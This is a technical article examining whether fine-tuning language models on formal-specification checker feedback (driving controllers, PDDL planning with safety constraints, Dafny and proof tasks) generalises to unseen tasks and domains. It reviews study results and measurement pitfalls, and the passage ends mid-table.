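# Does training a model to satisfy formal specifications carry over to tasks it has not seen?

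## How models are trained on checked specifications, and what "unseen" can mean

A formal specification is a rule written precisely enough for a computer program to check whether something satisfies it. Engineers have long used such rules to test circuits, software and controllers, and researchers now also use them to train language models. The model writes a driving procedure, a robot plan or a piece of code, a program checks the result against the rules, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that satisfy them. The main attraction is that this avoids much of the labour of collecting human judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a substitute for human raters for this reason.

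Training a model on checked specifications can increase the share of rules its outputs satisfy on the training tasks. It is less clear whether this gain extends to tasks, environments and rules not used in training. That depends on what the training changes and how much the new material differs from the old.

### Specifications and checkers

One of the fifteen driving rules that Yang and colleagues used runs, in words: always, if the traffic light is not green, do not go straight. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for rules about sequences of events, it becomes

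$$\Box(\neg\,\text{green traffic light} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{go straight})$$

Here □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". LTL also has operators for "eventually" (◇), "next" and "until", so it can express requirements about the order of events. For instance, the rule □(stop sign → ◇ stop) requires a car that meets a stop sign to stop at that moment or later.

Suppose a model receives the task "go straight at the traffic light". This invented answer satisfies the traffic-light rule:

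1. Observe the traffic light.
2. If the traffic light is green, go straight.
3. If the traffic light is not green, stop.

This one breaks it:

1. Observe the traffic light.
2. If the traffic light is green, check for a pedestrian in front.
3. If there is no pedestrian in front, go straight.

The light can turn red during the pedestrian check, and step 3 doesn't require the driver to look at the light again. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of fault in a real output for "turn right at the traffic light". The procedure was to check for cars from the left, then check for pedestrians, then turn. A car could arrive from the left between the last check and the turn. They doubt that a human reader would have caught the fault.

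A checker is the program that finds such faults. The driving work uses a model checker called NuSMV. Before NuSMV can check the steps, a second prompt rewords them using only a fixed list of conditions ("car from left", "green traffic light") and four actions (stop, turn left, turn right, go straight). An algorithm then converts the steps into a small state machine, the controller, with one state per step. A human expert or a system manual supplies the scenario, a second state machine that describes which conditions in the surroundings can hold together and which can follow which. NuSMV combines the two machines and searches every possible run from every starting state. If a run breaks the rule, NuSMV returns it as a counter-example.

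Robot planning uses a different language, PDDL. A domain file declares the types, predicates and actions, with each action's preconditions and effects, and a problem file lists the objects, initial state and goal (*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, 2026). PDDL version 3 can also constrain the whole plan. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that no block may ever stand on a fragile block. The usual checker is VAL, a plan validator that follows one plan from one initial state and tests the preconditions, constraints and goal. This is a narrower check than a model checker's search through all runs.

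### What a pass establishes

A successful check establishes that this output, in this model of the world, satisfies this rule. Each part of that sentence is a limit.

A verified controller may still break the rule in the real system if the model of the world is incomplete. Yang and colleagues prove that the controller satisfies the rule there if the scenario model captures every change of condition that the system allows. Their check also assumes that every action succeeds, but physical machines sometimes fail. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let a desktop robot arm execute only block-stacking plans that the checker had accepted. Of 19 accepted plans from their fully trained model, 5 failed because the arm placed a block imprecisely or could not reach the top of the stack.

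A specification may state the wrong rule, and then even a sound checker gives false assurance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, nearly all of language models' translations from plain English into PDDL were grammatical, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

The checker examines a controller or a plan, not the language model that wrote it, and the model may write something different when given the same prompt again. A proof about one controller for a right turn therefore does not cover the next one the model writes for a right turn, let alone one for a left turn. Whether training on the checker's verdicts improves outputs that no checker has examined is an empirical question, which a large number of verified training examples does not settle.

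### Three ways to turn a verdict into training

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the checker acts as a filter. Someone collects candidate outputs, discards those that fail, and trains the model to reproduce the rest. With prompts $x_i$ and accepted outputs $y_i$, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which amounts to making each accepted output more probable. The outputs need not come from the model itself. Fan and colleagues had a classical planning program solve their problems and kept the solutions that VAL validated. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), which trains a model to choose the next agent in a planning loop, describes the arrangement exactly: the verifier decides which data to accept and never enters the loss. The model consequently sees only successes. It gets no example of a plan that nearly works and breaks a rule.

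Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses failures as well. Yang and colleagues sampled several answers to each task, counted how many of the fifteen rules each satisfied, and formed pairs in which the answer with the higher count is the preferred one. With $m$ answers a task yields up to $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Training then widens the margin

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

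where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training. "Preferred" is a relative term here. An answer that satisfies nine rules beats one that satisfies seven, though it still breaks six. The pair also carries no record of which rules made the difference, so a rule about pedestrians and a rule about stop signs weigh the same.

Verifier-reward training is reinforcement learning with the checker's verdict as the reward. Its common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The current model writes a group of answers to one prompt, the checker scores each, and each answer receives an advantage

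$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with rewards above the group's mean more probable and answers below it less probable. Fan and colleagues use the simplest form, which leaves out the division. The rewards can be finer than pass or fail. Xu and colleagues give 1 to a successful plan, −1 to an unreadable one, and values in between to plans that fail partway. On their scale, a group of four plans might receive 1 for a success, −0.2 for a safe plan that misses the goal, −0.8 for a plan with an impossible action, and −1 for an unreadable plan. The mean is −0.25, so the undivided advantages are 1.25, 0.05, −0.55 and −0.75. Training slightly encourages the plan that missed the goal because its reward is just above the mean. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that in GRPO an answer's advantage depends entirely on its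 value relative to other answers to the same prompt.

If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens constantly when a model cannot yet do the task at all, so verifier-reward training for planning usually starts from a model that has already gone through some SFT. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* because the rewards were too sparse without SFT.

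*DeepSeekMath* describes all these methods in one framework. Each method raises or lowers the log-probability of particular outputs, and the methods differ in where the outputs come from, what scores them, and how large a coefficient the score produces. SFT uses a fixed collection of outputs, and its coefficient is always 1. DPO uses outputs from the model as it stood after SFT, while GRPO uses outputs from the current model and its coefficient can be negative.

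Every term in these updates concerns an output to a training prompt, so the mathematics does not guarantee any improvement on other prompts. Any such improvement occurs because the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, and a change that helps with a right turn may also help with a left turn.

### Hidden and visible specifications

Training setups also differ in whether the model is ever shown the rules. This matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm, but papers seldom draw attention to it.

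In the driving work, the specification is hidden from the model. The prompt contains only a generic instruction to be helpful and safe, followed by the words "Steps for" and the name of the task. The checker applies the fifteen rules, which influence the model only through the ranking of its answers. Anything the model learns from the rules is stored in its parameters.

Fan et al. and Xu et al. place the constraint in the prompt, next to the problem description. The specification is therefore visible to the model, and training can reward the model for reading the constraint and acting on it.

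The two set-ups permit different kinds of transfer. A model trained on hidden rules may well apply what it learned to a new task under the same rules. But if the rules change at test time, its prompt stays the same, and so does the distribution of its answers. It can still satisfy a new rule by luck, or because the rule resembles an old one or ordinary good sense, but only a model that receives the rule as input can adjust its answers to it.

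A model needs the specification in its input to respond to it, but that is not enough. Xu and colleagues showed this using problems in which an added constraint rules out the obvious plan but leaves another possible. In one, a worker must tighten nut 1 before nut 2, whereas the planner's first solution had tightened them in the opposite order. They trained the same small model by SFT on equal amounts of different data and tested it on constrained problems. The model trained on plans without constraints succeeded on 3.5% of them. Many of its plans failed for other reasons, but even among those that reached the goal, 80% violated the constraint. The model trained on problems where the constraint changes the answer succeeded on 59%, and fewer than 1% of its goal-reaching plans violated the constraint. Both models were given the constraint at test time, but only the second had been trained on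 problems that required using it.

### Five kinds of novelty

"Unseen" can mean at least five things. The table orders them by how much changes between training and test.

| What is new | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Task, scenario, specifications, domain | A second answer to "turn right at the traffic light" |
| Task | Scenario, specifications, domain | A left turn at the traffic light, after training on right turns there |
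| Scenario | Specifications, domain | A roundabout, after training only on junctions with lights or stop signs |
| Specification | Domain | A rule against turning left while a pedestrian is at the left, after training on other rules |
| Domain | At most the language of tasks and rules | Stacking blocks, after training on ferrying cars |

The order reflects the amount of change, which need not match difficulty. An awkward new task can be harder than an easy new scenario. Some of the categories also overlap. A PDDL problem file contains the objects, the initial state and the goal, so a "new problem" in the planning literature usually means a new task in somewhat altered surroundings. New specifications also differ in how new they are. Xu and colleagues draw all their constraints from four patterns, such as "this before that" and "never use this resource". An ordering rule about two other nuts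 is much less demanding for a model than a pattern it has never seen.

A reworded problem is not a new task. Xu and colleagues write each problem in both PDDL and English, and they put both versions together in either the training set or the test set, so that a test in English doesn't contain problems the model was trained on in PDDL.

Papers do not always label their tests according to these distinctions. Fan and colleagues define "cross-domain" generalisation as success on problems from any domain in a given collection. They trained their models on all four domains of the collection together and tested them on new problems from the same four. In the table's terms, this tests new tasks in familiar domains. Belcamino and colleagues trained on ten domains, then tested separately on held-out problems from those ten and on problems from two domains not used in training. The "cross-domain" results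 in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Generalisation gap and transfer ratio

The basic measurement is the satisfaction rate, which is either the share of specifications that the checker finds satisfied or the share of outputs that satisfy all their specifications. An output that satisfies 14 of 15 specifications scores 93% by the first measure and 0% by the second.

Write $T_0$ and $T_1$ for the satisfaction rate on training tasks before and after training, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the rate on held-out tasks, which are tasks kept out of training. Then

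$$\text{generalisation gap} = T_1 - H_1 \qquad\qquad \text{transfer ratio} = \frac{H_1-H_0}{T_1-T_0}$$

The gap is the difference between the success rates on training and held-out tasks at the end of training. The transfer ratio divides the gain on held-out tasks by the gain on training tasks, so the ratio, not the gap, measures how far training carried over. Suppose, with invented figures, that training lifts the rate on training tasks from 50% to 90% and the rate on held-out tasks from 80% to 85%. The transfer ratio is only 5/40, or about 0.13, even though the gap of 5 points suggests excellent generalisation. The gap is small because the held-out tasks were easy, and the model did most of them correctly before training. Suppose another model goes from 20% to 80% on training tasks and from 15% to 60% on held-out tasks. Its gap is wider, at 20 points, but its ratio is 0.75, so the held-out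 tasks gained three quarters as much as the training tasks.

The ratio has weaknesses too. In the first example, the held-out tasks had only 20 points left to gain, so even a perfect final score would have given a ratio of 0.5. The ratio is also unstable when the gain on training tasks is small, and on small test sets it needs a statistical interval whatever the size of that gain. Publishing all four rates is safest. Terminology also varies. Belcamino and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the difference in success rate between new problems in trained domains and problems in new domains, which leaves out the rate on training items.

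Measured transfer also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The smallest model of Xu and colleagues scored 0% on held-out problems before any training, mainly because 98.5% of its outputs were in the wrong format. SFT raised the score to 59%, and GRPO then raised it to 70.5%. Computing a transfer ratio from the untrained model counts learning the format as transfer. Starting from the SFT model removes most of that and leaves a gain of 11.5 points. This gain matches the fall in plans with an impossible action, from 36.5% to 25%. It does not come from better obedience to the safety constraints, since recorded safety violations stayed at 0.5%.

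## The case that gains carry over to new tasks

The basic argument for expecting transfer is that the same rule can apply to many tasks. For example, a car must not turn right into the path of a car coming from the left, whether it is turning at a traffic light, at a stop sign or off a roundabout. If a model learns to follow this rule at traffic lights, it will probably follow it at stop signs too. The argument is a good one wherever a few rules cover many tasks.

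The argument covers seven of the fifteen rules used by Yang and colleagues, because those seven apply whatever the car is doing. For example, a car that meets a pedestrian must stop at some point, and a car at a green light must eventually move. A procedure for any task can break these seven rules, so every training task gives the model practice with them.

The argument needs a further assumption for the other eight rules, which forbid a particular manoeuvre under particular conditions. A procedure that only turns right automatically passes any rule about left turns, so the checker's result gives no information about left turns. Training on right turns would improve left turns only if the model learned something more general, such as the habit of checking every relevant condition at the moment of acting.

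Gains could carry over to new tasks because a language model's pretraining text already covers a great deal about driving, including what a red light means. Training may only have to make the model write down checks that it would otherwise leave out, and that change is not tied to one manoeuvre. If so, held-out tasks should improve about as much as training tasks, as long as the rules, surroundings and vocabulary stay the same.

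### The driving study

Yang and colleagues ran an early experiment on this question with Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023. Their worked example is "turn right at the traffic light".

Before training, the model wrote five steps for turning right at a traffic light: watch the light, move forward when it turns green, look left for traffic, check for pedestrians on the right if no traffic is coming, and turn "if it is safe". The rewording prompt changed the last step to "if the pedestrian at right is not present, turn right". The controller built from these steps leaves a state when the condition on an outgoing transition holds, and otherwise waits.

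The rule at stake is

$$\Box(\text{car from left} \lor \text{pedestrian at right} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{turn right})$$

where ∨ means "or". NuSMV found a run of three states that breaks it:

1. No car is coming from the left, so the controller moves on to the pedestrian check.
2. The controller checks for pedestrians, or waits for one to clear.
3. The light has turned red and a car is now coming from the left. The last transition only asks about pedestrians, so the controller turns right in front of the car.

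After training, the model wrote three steps, which were to observe the light, check for a car from the left and a pedestrian on the right, and turn if there is neither. Both conditions are now checked in the same transition as the turn, so nothing can change between the check and the turn. This controller satisfies all fifteen rules. It observes the traffic light but doesn't use the result, which the rules permit because none of them forbids a right turn on red when no car comes from the left.

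This kind of repair should carry over. Putting the conditions into the same step as the action works just as well for a left turn, as the second worked example in Yang and colleagues shows. For a left turn with a turn signal, the untrained model's procedure had the car wait for the green arrow, then wait for oncoming traffic to clear, then turn. The arrow might have gone out by then, so the procedure failed the rule on turning left without a green arrow while other cars approach. The trained model's procedure has the car stop if the arrow is not green and turn if it is, and it passes all fifteen rules. It also no longer has the car check for oncoming traffic, because no rule requires that under a green arrow.

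Two examples cannot establish transfer, and Yang and colleagues do not say whether either turn was among the training tasks. The quantitative evidence comes from a separate experiment.

Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 preference pairs, but they do not report the number of tasks, $N$, or the number of answers per task, $m$. The number of pairs is a poor guide to the number of tasks, because $N$ tasks can yield up to $N \times m(m-1)/2$ pairs. For example, 3,000 pairs could come from as few as 67 tasks with 10 answers each, or 16 tasks with 20 answers each.

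Yang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and saved a copy of the model every 20. Each copy wrote controllers for various driving tasks, and NuSMV checked each controller against the fifteen rules. The share of satisfied rules rose from 60% (9 rules) to above 90% (about 14). They also plotted separate curves for tasks in the training data and validation tasks outside it, and both curves rise over the 200 epochs.

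That is the main positive finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The published version plots the validation curve without giving its values. It also doesn't give the number of validation tasks or specify whether the 60% and 90% refer to training tasks, validation tasks or both together. Readers can therefore see the direction of the effect on new tasks but can't calculate a transfer ratio from the stated figures. If there were only a few validation tasks, a single one could move the curve considerably.

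Yang and colleagues also checked the gain itself in Carla, a driving simulator. They ran controllers from before and after training and recorded how often each of the first five rules held. All five held more often after training. Carla does not depend on the hand-built scenario models, so the improvement is not just an artifact of those models. They did not separate training tasks from validation tasks in this comparison.

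### What the validation tasks had in common with the training tasks

The validation set held out tasks and nothing else. The validation tasks shared with training:

- all fifteen rules
- the scenario models, which cover an ordinary traffic light, a light with a left-turn signal, a two-way stop, a roundabout and a wide median, and which Yang and colleagues merged into one
- the ten conditions and four actions that a controller may contain
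- the wording of the prompt, apart from the name of the task.

Three manoeuvres and five kinds of junction give only about fifteen basic combinations, so a validation task probably closely resembled a training task, such as the same turn at a different junction.

The result is still useful to an engineer with a fixed rule book, a fixed vehicle and a known set of junctions, who mostly wants to know whether the model can handle a manoeuvre it wasn't trained on. The validation curve is the right test for that, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle a sixteenth rule or a sixth kind of junction.

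Yang and colleagues expect some overfitting to the knowledge and vocabulary of driving. They find this acceptable because they wanted a model for driving tasks and were not trying to improve the model in general. They add that the overfitting gives stronger guarantees that outputs satisfy critical rules.

A model is usually called overfitted when it does well on its training tasks and badly on similar new ones, but Yang and colleagues use the word to mean specialisation in one domain. A model can specialise in driving and still handle new driving tasks well, so their defence is consistent with transfer inside the domain, but they give up any claim of transfer beyond it. The remark about guarantees is harder to accept, because specialisation does not replace checking each controller.

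### Learned rules or learned vocabulary

A more serious objection is that part of the gain may have little to do with the rules. The checker evaluates only a reworded version of the model's output, and the rewording can introduce faults.

The right-turn example shows this. The untrained model wrote that the driver should turn "if it is safe". A human driver would take that to include another look to the left. The rewording step kept only the condition that no pedestrian was present, and the checker then found that a check for cars was missing. The trained model named both the car and the pedestrian, in terms close to the official list of conditions, so less could be lost in the rewording. The improvement in this example is partly better driving procedure and partly wording that keeps its meaning when reworded.

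Yang and colleagues openly count fewer rewording mistakes among the goals of the training. But a score that combines the two effects cannot show how much of each carried over to the validation tasks. Vocabulary carries over more easily, since every driving task uses the same ten conditions and four actions. One remedy would be for a single fixed model to do all the rewording, before and after training, and for people to check a sample of its work.

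The published comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning, which never saw the fifteen rules. It would also be useful to test that model with the rules in its prompt. *LAD-VF* (2025) criticises fine-tuning on formal feedback for needing more data, and instead uses the checker's feedback to rewrite the prompt, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. If a better prompt raises compliance, then some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from instructions that a prompt could have supplied.

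A follow-up from the same group avoids most of the vocabulary problem. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) give the model a list of the robot's functions and have it write a program that calls them. An algorithm converts the program into an automaton by following its syntax tree, so no language model rewords anything. They use SFT to train the model on the programs that pass the check, and report a 30 percent improvement in the probability that a generated plan meets the specifications. Vague wording can't explain that improvement, but part of it might still come from programs that are easier to parse, because the conversion handles only a fixed set of program structures.

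The follow-up also proves that if two plans each satisfy a safety rule, running one after the other satisfies it too, provided the switch between them does not itself break the rule. This covers any new task that someone can solve by chaining checked plans. The proof holds regardless of whether a trained model wrote the plans, so it supports reusing checked plans but is not evidence about the effects of training.

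### Constraints in the prompt

Fan and colleagues put the constraints in the prompt and reported errors in enough detail to separate some of the effects that the driving study mixes together.

Their model, SafeGen-LLM, plans in four domains. Each has its own constraints, and these are typical:

- **Blocksworld:** a robot restacks blocks, and one named block must be on the table before another is.
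- **Ferry:** a ferry carries cars between locations, and it must visit certain locations before it delivers each car.
- **Grippers:** a robot with two grippers moves objects between rooms, and it may never use one of the grippers.
- **Spanner:** a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts, in a set order and with at most one visit to the tool shed.

Fan and colleagues describe the training set differently in the main text and the appendix. The main text gives 1,000 training problems per domain, 500 for SFT and another 500 for GRPO. The appendix gives 500 in total, used for both stages. This matters a little because, if both stages used the same problems, the further gain from GRPO came from the new training signal and not from extra problems. The test set has 50 problems per domain.

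Two models were trained on all four domains at once. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which the plan reached the goal and broke no constraint.

| Model and stage | Blocksworld | Ferry | Grippers | Spanner | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, after SFT | 70 | 86 | 92 | 100 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, after GRPO | 88 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 95.5 |
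| Llama-8B, untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-8B, after SFT | 50 | 80 | 66 | 92 | 72.0 |
| Llama-8B, after GRPO | 78 | 88 | 82 | 94 | 85.5 |

A third model, Mistral-7B, was trained and tested only on Blocksworld. It went from 0% to 66% after SFT and 82% after GRPO. All three models therefore made large gains on new problems.

Fan and colleagues call the four-domain result cross-domain generalisation, though all four domains were in the training data. In their conclusion, they accurately describe it as generalisation to unseen problems "across a set of training domains". In the abstract, they make the stronger claim of generalisation to novel safety properties. The main experiment doesn't test that, because each domain has the same set of safety constraints in training and testing. Belcamino and colleagues found that a model trained in a similar way failed on domains absent from its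 training data.

The problems are also small, which limits how new a test problem can be. Blocksworld problems have three to six blocks. Spanner problems have two or three spanners, two nuts and three or four locations. If Spanner problems differed only in where the spanners lie, there would be 9 + 16 + 27 + 64 = 116 possible problems, far fewer than the 550 in the training and test sets. The nuts, the worker or the constraints may also vary, and Fan and colleagues removed equivalent problems when they generated the data. Even so, interpreting the perfect score on Spanner requires counting how many test problems have a near-duplicate in training.

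### Learned format and learned safety

Success rates don't show what the model learned. VAL's verdicts give more detail, because Fan and colleagues used them to sort each failed plan into one of four groups. The results below are numbers of plans out of 200 for each row, converted from percentages.

| Model and stage | Unreadable | Impossible action | Broke a constraint | Missed the goal | Success |
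|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 51 | 120 | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B, after SFT | 0 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 174 |
| Qwen3-14B, after GRPO | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 191 |
| Llama-8B, untrained | 111 | 81 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-8B, after SFT | 0 | 36 | 13 | 7 | 144 |
| Llama-8B, after GRPO | 0 | 22 | 4 | 3 | 171 |

Most of the improvement from SFT came from the Qwen model learning to write plans in the required form and respect each action's preconditions, rather than from learning safety. Before SFT, 171 of its 200 plans were unreadable or contained an impossible action. The planning skills it learned are useful and carried over to new problems, but any planning data would teach them, with or without safety constraints.

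In the column for broken constraints, Llama's count rises from 8 to 13 after SFT because, before training, nearly all its plans failed for other reasons before a constraint could come into play. Its plans did not become more dangerous. Fan and colleagues point out the same effect for Mistral, which broke constraints in only 2% of cases before training. A fairer measure is the share of plans that break a constraint, counting only plans with no format error and no impossible action.

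Only Qwen on Grippers allows a real before-and-after comparison on this measure. The untrained model had the constraint in its prompt, but 23 of the 27 plans it produced without either of those errors broke it. After SFT, 2 of 48 such plans broke the constraint, and after GRPO 1 of 50 did, even though the trained model had not seen these problems. This is the best evidence in the study that something about safety carried over, as distinct from PDDL syntax.

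This evidence has a gap, though. The example constraint for Grippers forbids one particular gripper. If most training problems forbade the same gripper, the model could have learned to use the other one without reading the constraint. Swapping the forbidden gripper in the test problems would show whether it had. Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether a model reads its constraints by comparing training data with and without them, but they too used familiar kinds of constraint.

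The gains from GRPO are more evenly divided. Qwen produced 17 more successful plans after GRPO than after SFT, a net change that corresponds to 8 fewer plans with impossible actions, 7 fewer with broken constraints and 2 fewer with missed goals. Llama produced 27 more, with net reductions of 14, 9 and 4 in the same order. So roughly a third or more of GRPO's gain on new problems came from better compliance with constraints. The reward encourages this, because Fan and colleagues score a broken constraint lower than an impossible action, and an impossible action lower than a missed goal. The counts are small, and a fall from 8 unsafe plans to 1 could easily have been somewhat larger or smaller with another 200 problems.

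Fan and colleagues report these rates only for test problems, so the generalisation gap between training and test problems cannot be calculated. The test success rates are so high that the gap for Qwen cannot exceed 4.5 points on average, but this is partly because the problems are easy for a trained model.

Another experiment replaced training with feedback from SafePilot, a program that detects errors in a plan and prompts the model to try again. With this feedback, the untrained Qwen model solved 50% of the problems in Blocksworld and Grippers and none in the other two domains, averaging 4.13 tries per problem. The GRPO-trained model solved 97.5% overall, averaging 1.16 tries, so a few rounds of feedback did not make up for the lack of training.

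### New notation

Fan and colleagues then gave the fully trained Qwen model, which had trained only on PDDL, its test problems in other notations. An automatic converter rewrote the problem files as structured English, with sentences such as "Block b3 is on block b2", and as JSON, a common data format. Average success was 95.5% in PDDL, 92.5% in JSON and 84.0% in English.

The model hardly ever produced an unreadable plan, whichever notation it received, so the output format it had learned was stable. The errors that did increase are informative:

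| Input | Impossible action | Broke a constraint | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL | 8 | 1 | 191 |
| JSON | 8 | 5 | 185 |
| English | 23 | 8 | 168 |

These are again counts out of 200. With JSON, the model made as many impossible moves as with PDDL, but it broke constraints five times instead of once. Its planning carried over to the new notation, and its adherence to constraints carried over slightly less well. Four extra failures are not many, but in English too, broken constraints rose more than impossible actions, increasing eightfold while impossible actions roughly tripled.

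This is real but limited transfer. It shows that the model did not simply match strings of PDDL, but a template produced all the English, so the model never had to handle the loose phrasing a person would use, and the underlying domains and constraints were familiar.

### Verified programs and proofs

The argument at the start of this section depends on many tasks sharing a few rules. Program verification is a harder case because each program has its own specification, and only the specification language and verifier stay the same.

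*DafnyPro* (2026) tests this in Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications and a verifier that checks them. The fine-tuning data included none of the 197 test programs and no model's attempts at them. With five attempts per program, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B improved by 13% over its base model. Models trained only on correct solutions did slightly better on the first attempt, while models also trained on explanations of errors did better after five. Using the solutions-only model for three attempts and the model also trained on explanations for two gave the highest success rate, 69.5%. The model trained on explanations had become better at using the verifier's error messages, a skill that applies to any Dafny program.

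In *From Informal to Formal*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range, with five formal languages and six kinds of task. They collected proofs and specifications from public code repositories, discarded those that failed verification, and had GPT-4o describe the rest in English. This gave about 14,000 training examples, called FM-ALPACA, and about 4,000 test examples. They divided the data by proof, so that pieces of the same proof could not appear in both the training and test sets.

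After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate at writing a segment of a proof from a description rose from 1% to 30% in Coq, from 6% to 22% in Lean 4 and from 8% to 25% in Dafny. Gains on other tasks were smaller or absent, and its success rate at filling a gap in the middle of a proof fell from 5% to 0% in Coq and from 13% to 0% in Dafny. Segment writing accounts for about 80% of the training examples, so the model improved most on the kind of task it trained on most. But the number of examples cannot fully explain the results, because gap filling had twice as many as completing an unfinished proof, on which the model mostly improved. Cao and colleagues conclude that gap filling needs a different fine-tuning strategy.

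The distinction between form and substance also appears in the results for ACSL, a language for annotating C programs. After training, 89% of Llama's segments passed the syntax and basic checks, up from none, but only 17% were strong enough for the verifier to prove the property in question. Five of the six models trained on FM-ALPACA reached the same 17% (11 of 63 segments), although their scores on the basic checks ranged from 87% to 98%.

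Cao and colleagues also asked whether formal training helps outside formal verification. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general instruction dataset, either UltraChat or Tulu 3, with and without FM-ALPACA, and tested it on mathematics (MATH and GSM8K), general reasoning (BBH) and Python programming (HumanEval and MBPP).

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | MBPP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
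| UltraChat | 17.5 | 61.3 | 62.6 | 19.5 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
| UltraChat and FM-ALPACA | 16.2 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 41.5 |
| Tulu 3 | 27.4 | 75.8 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| Tulu 3 and FM-ALPACA | 29.5 | 75.4 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 56.4 |

(The means are simple averages of the five scores. For the two Tulu 3 rows the published averages are 55.01 and 55.76, which the individual scores do not reproduce.)

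Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that formal data may improve coding, reasoning and mathematics, but the figures support a much weaker claim. With UltraChat, the whole gain comes from HumanEval. The average of the other four tests, including MBPP, which also tests short Python programs, fell by about half a point. If the model had improved at programming in general, its scores on both programming tests should have risen. It seems more likely that training on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, had left the model poor at giving code in the form HumanEval requires, and that any data containing code would have helped.

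The Tulu 3 rows fit that explanation. Tulu 3 already contains programming data, and its HumanEval gain shrinks to 0.6 points, which is one problem out of 164. The largest remaining gain is 2.1 points on MATH, while GSM8K, the other mathematics test, falls by 0.4. The experiment did not include a model trained on 14,000 extra examples of ordinary code or mathematics in place of the formal ones, so even the MATH gain could come from additional technical training data of any kind.

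## The case that gains stay inside the trained domains

A simple procedure can solve every problem in a planning domain. In Ferry, where the ferry carries one car at a time, the procedure is to sail to a misplaced car, load it, sail to its destination, unload it, and repeat until every car is in place. A model that has learned this procedure from a few thousand examples can solve Ferry problems it has never seen. But the procedure doesn't help with stacking blocks or tightening nuts, and a model can apply it without any general ability to plan.

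Testing a model on new problems from a trained domain cannot show whether it has learned a recipe for that domain or a general ability to plan. The test problems normally come from the same generator as the training problems, a program that fills a fixed pattern with random objects, starting positions and goals. A random split keeps the test problems out of training, but they still follow the same pattern, so both kinds of model could get the same high score. The success rates that Fan and colleagues reported for new problems in four trained domains fit either explanation. Distinguishing between them requires testing the model in a domain for which it has no recipe.

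### Ten trained domains and two new ones

In January 2026 Belcamino and colleagues published a test of this kind. They generated planning problems with a tool called Gideon, which uses a configuration file for each domain to set the available objects, the facts that may hold at the start and in the goal, and the probability of each choice. A classical planner solved the problems, VAL checked the plans, and Gideon discarded duplicates. The resulting dataset had 40,000 examples, 4,000 from each of ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, on four fifths of the examples and kept the rest for validation.

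They then tested the model on 1,000 further problems from the ten trained domains and on 500 problems from two domains not used in training, Rover and Briefcase. After three epochs of SFT, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of the problems in the trained domains and for none of the 500 in the new domains.

Belcamino and colleagues do not report how the untrained model did on Rover and Briefcase. But the success rate after training is zero, so the gain cannot be positive, and neither can the transfer ratio.

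Rover and Briefcase might be too hard for such a small model. Training another copy of the model on those two domains would have tested this, but the study did not include that control. Difficulty does vary between domains, since the model solved every Spanner problem but only 16% of the problems in Satellite, one of its training domains. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the model solved no Briefcase problems, because Briefcase in its usual form is about carrying objects between places, much like Ferry and Transport, where the model solved 99% and 84%.

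### How the plans failed

When Belcamino and colleagues read the failed plans for Rover and Briefcase, they found correct syntax, actions with the right kinds of arguments, and relatively few actions with unmet preconditions. The plans mostly looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

So the model's ability to write legal moves did carry over to Rover, a new domain, but it couldn't choose the moves that lead to the goal. Training contained no Rover plans, so the model presumably took the names and arguments of Rover's actions from the domain file in its prompt. We would expect this failure if the model had learned the general form of plans but had learned how to reach the goal separately for each domain.

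The scoring hides this partial success, because a plan of thirty legal moves that never reaches the goal scores the same as gibberish. Preconditions are rules too, and compliance with them seems to have carried over much better than success at reaching the goal. This matters when the main concern is a safety constraint, since a plan can respect the constraint throughout and still miss the goal. However, the evidence is only qualitative. The study does not report how many plans were legal or whether the untrained model's plans were inspected in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the legality came from training.

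### Renamed symbols, compact plans and verifier rewards

Belcamino and colleagues repeated the experiment with three changes to the training to find out what the model had learned. The table gives the percentage of valid plans for 100 test problems in each trained domain and 500 in the new ones.

| Domain | Standard SFT | Renamed symbols | Compact plans | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
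| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
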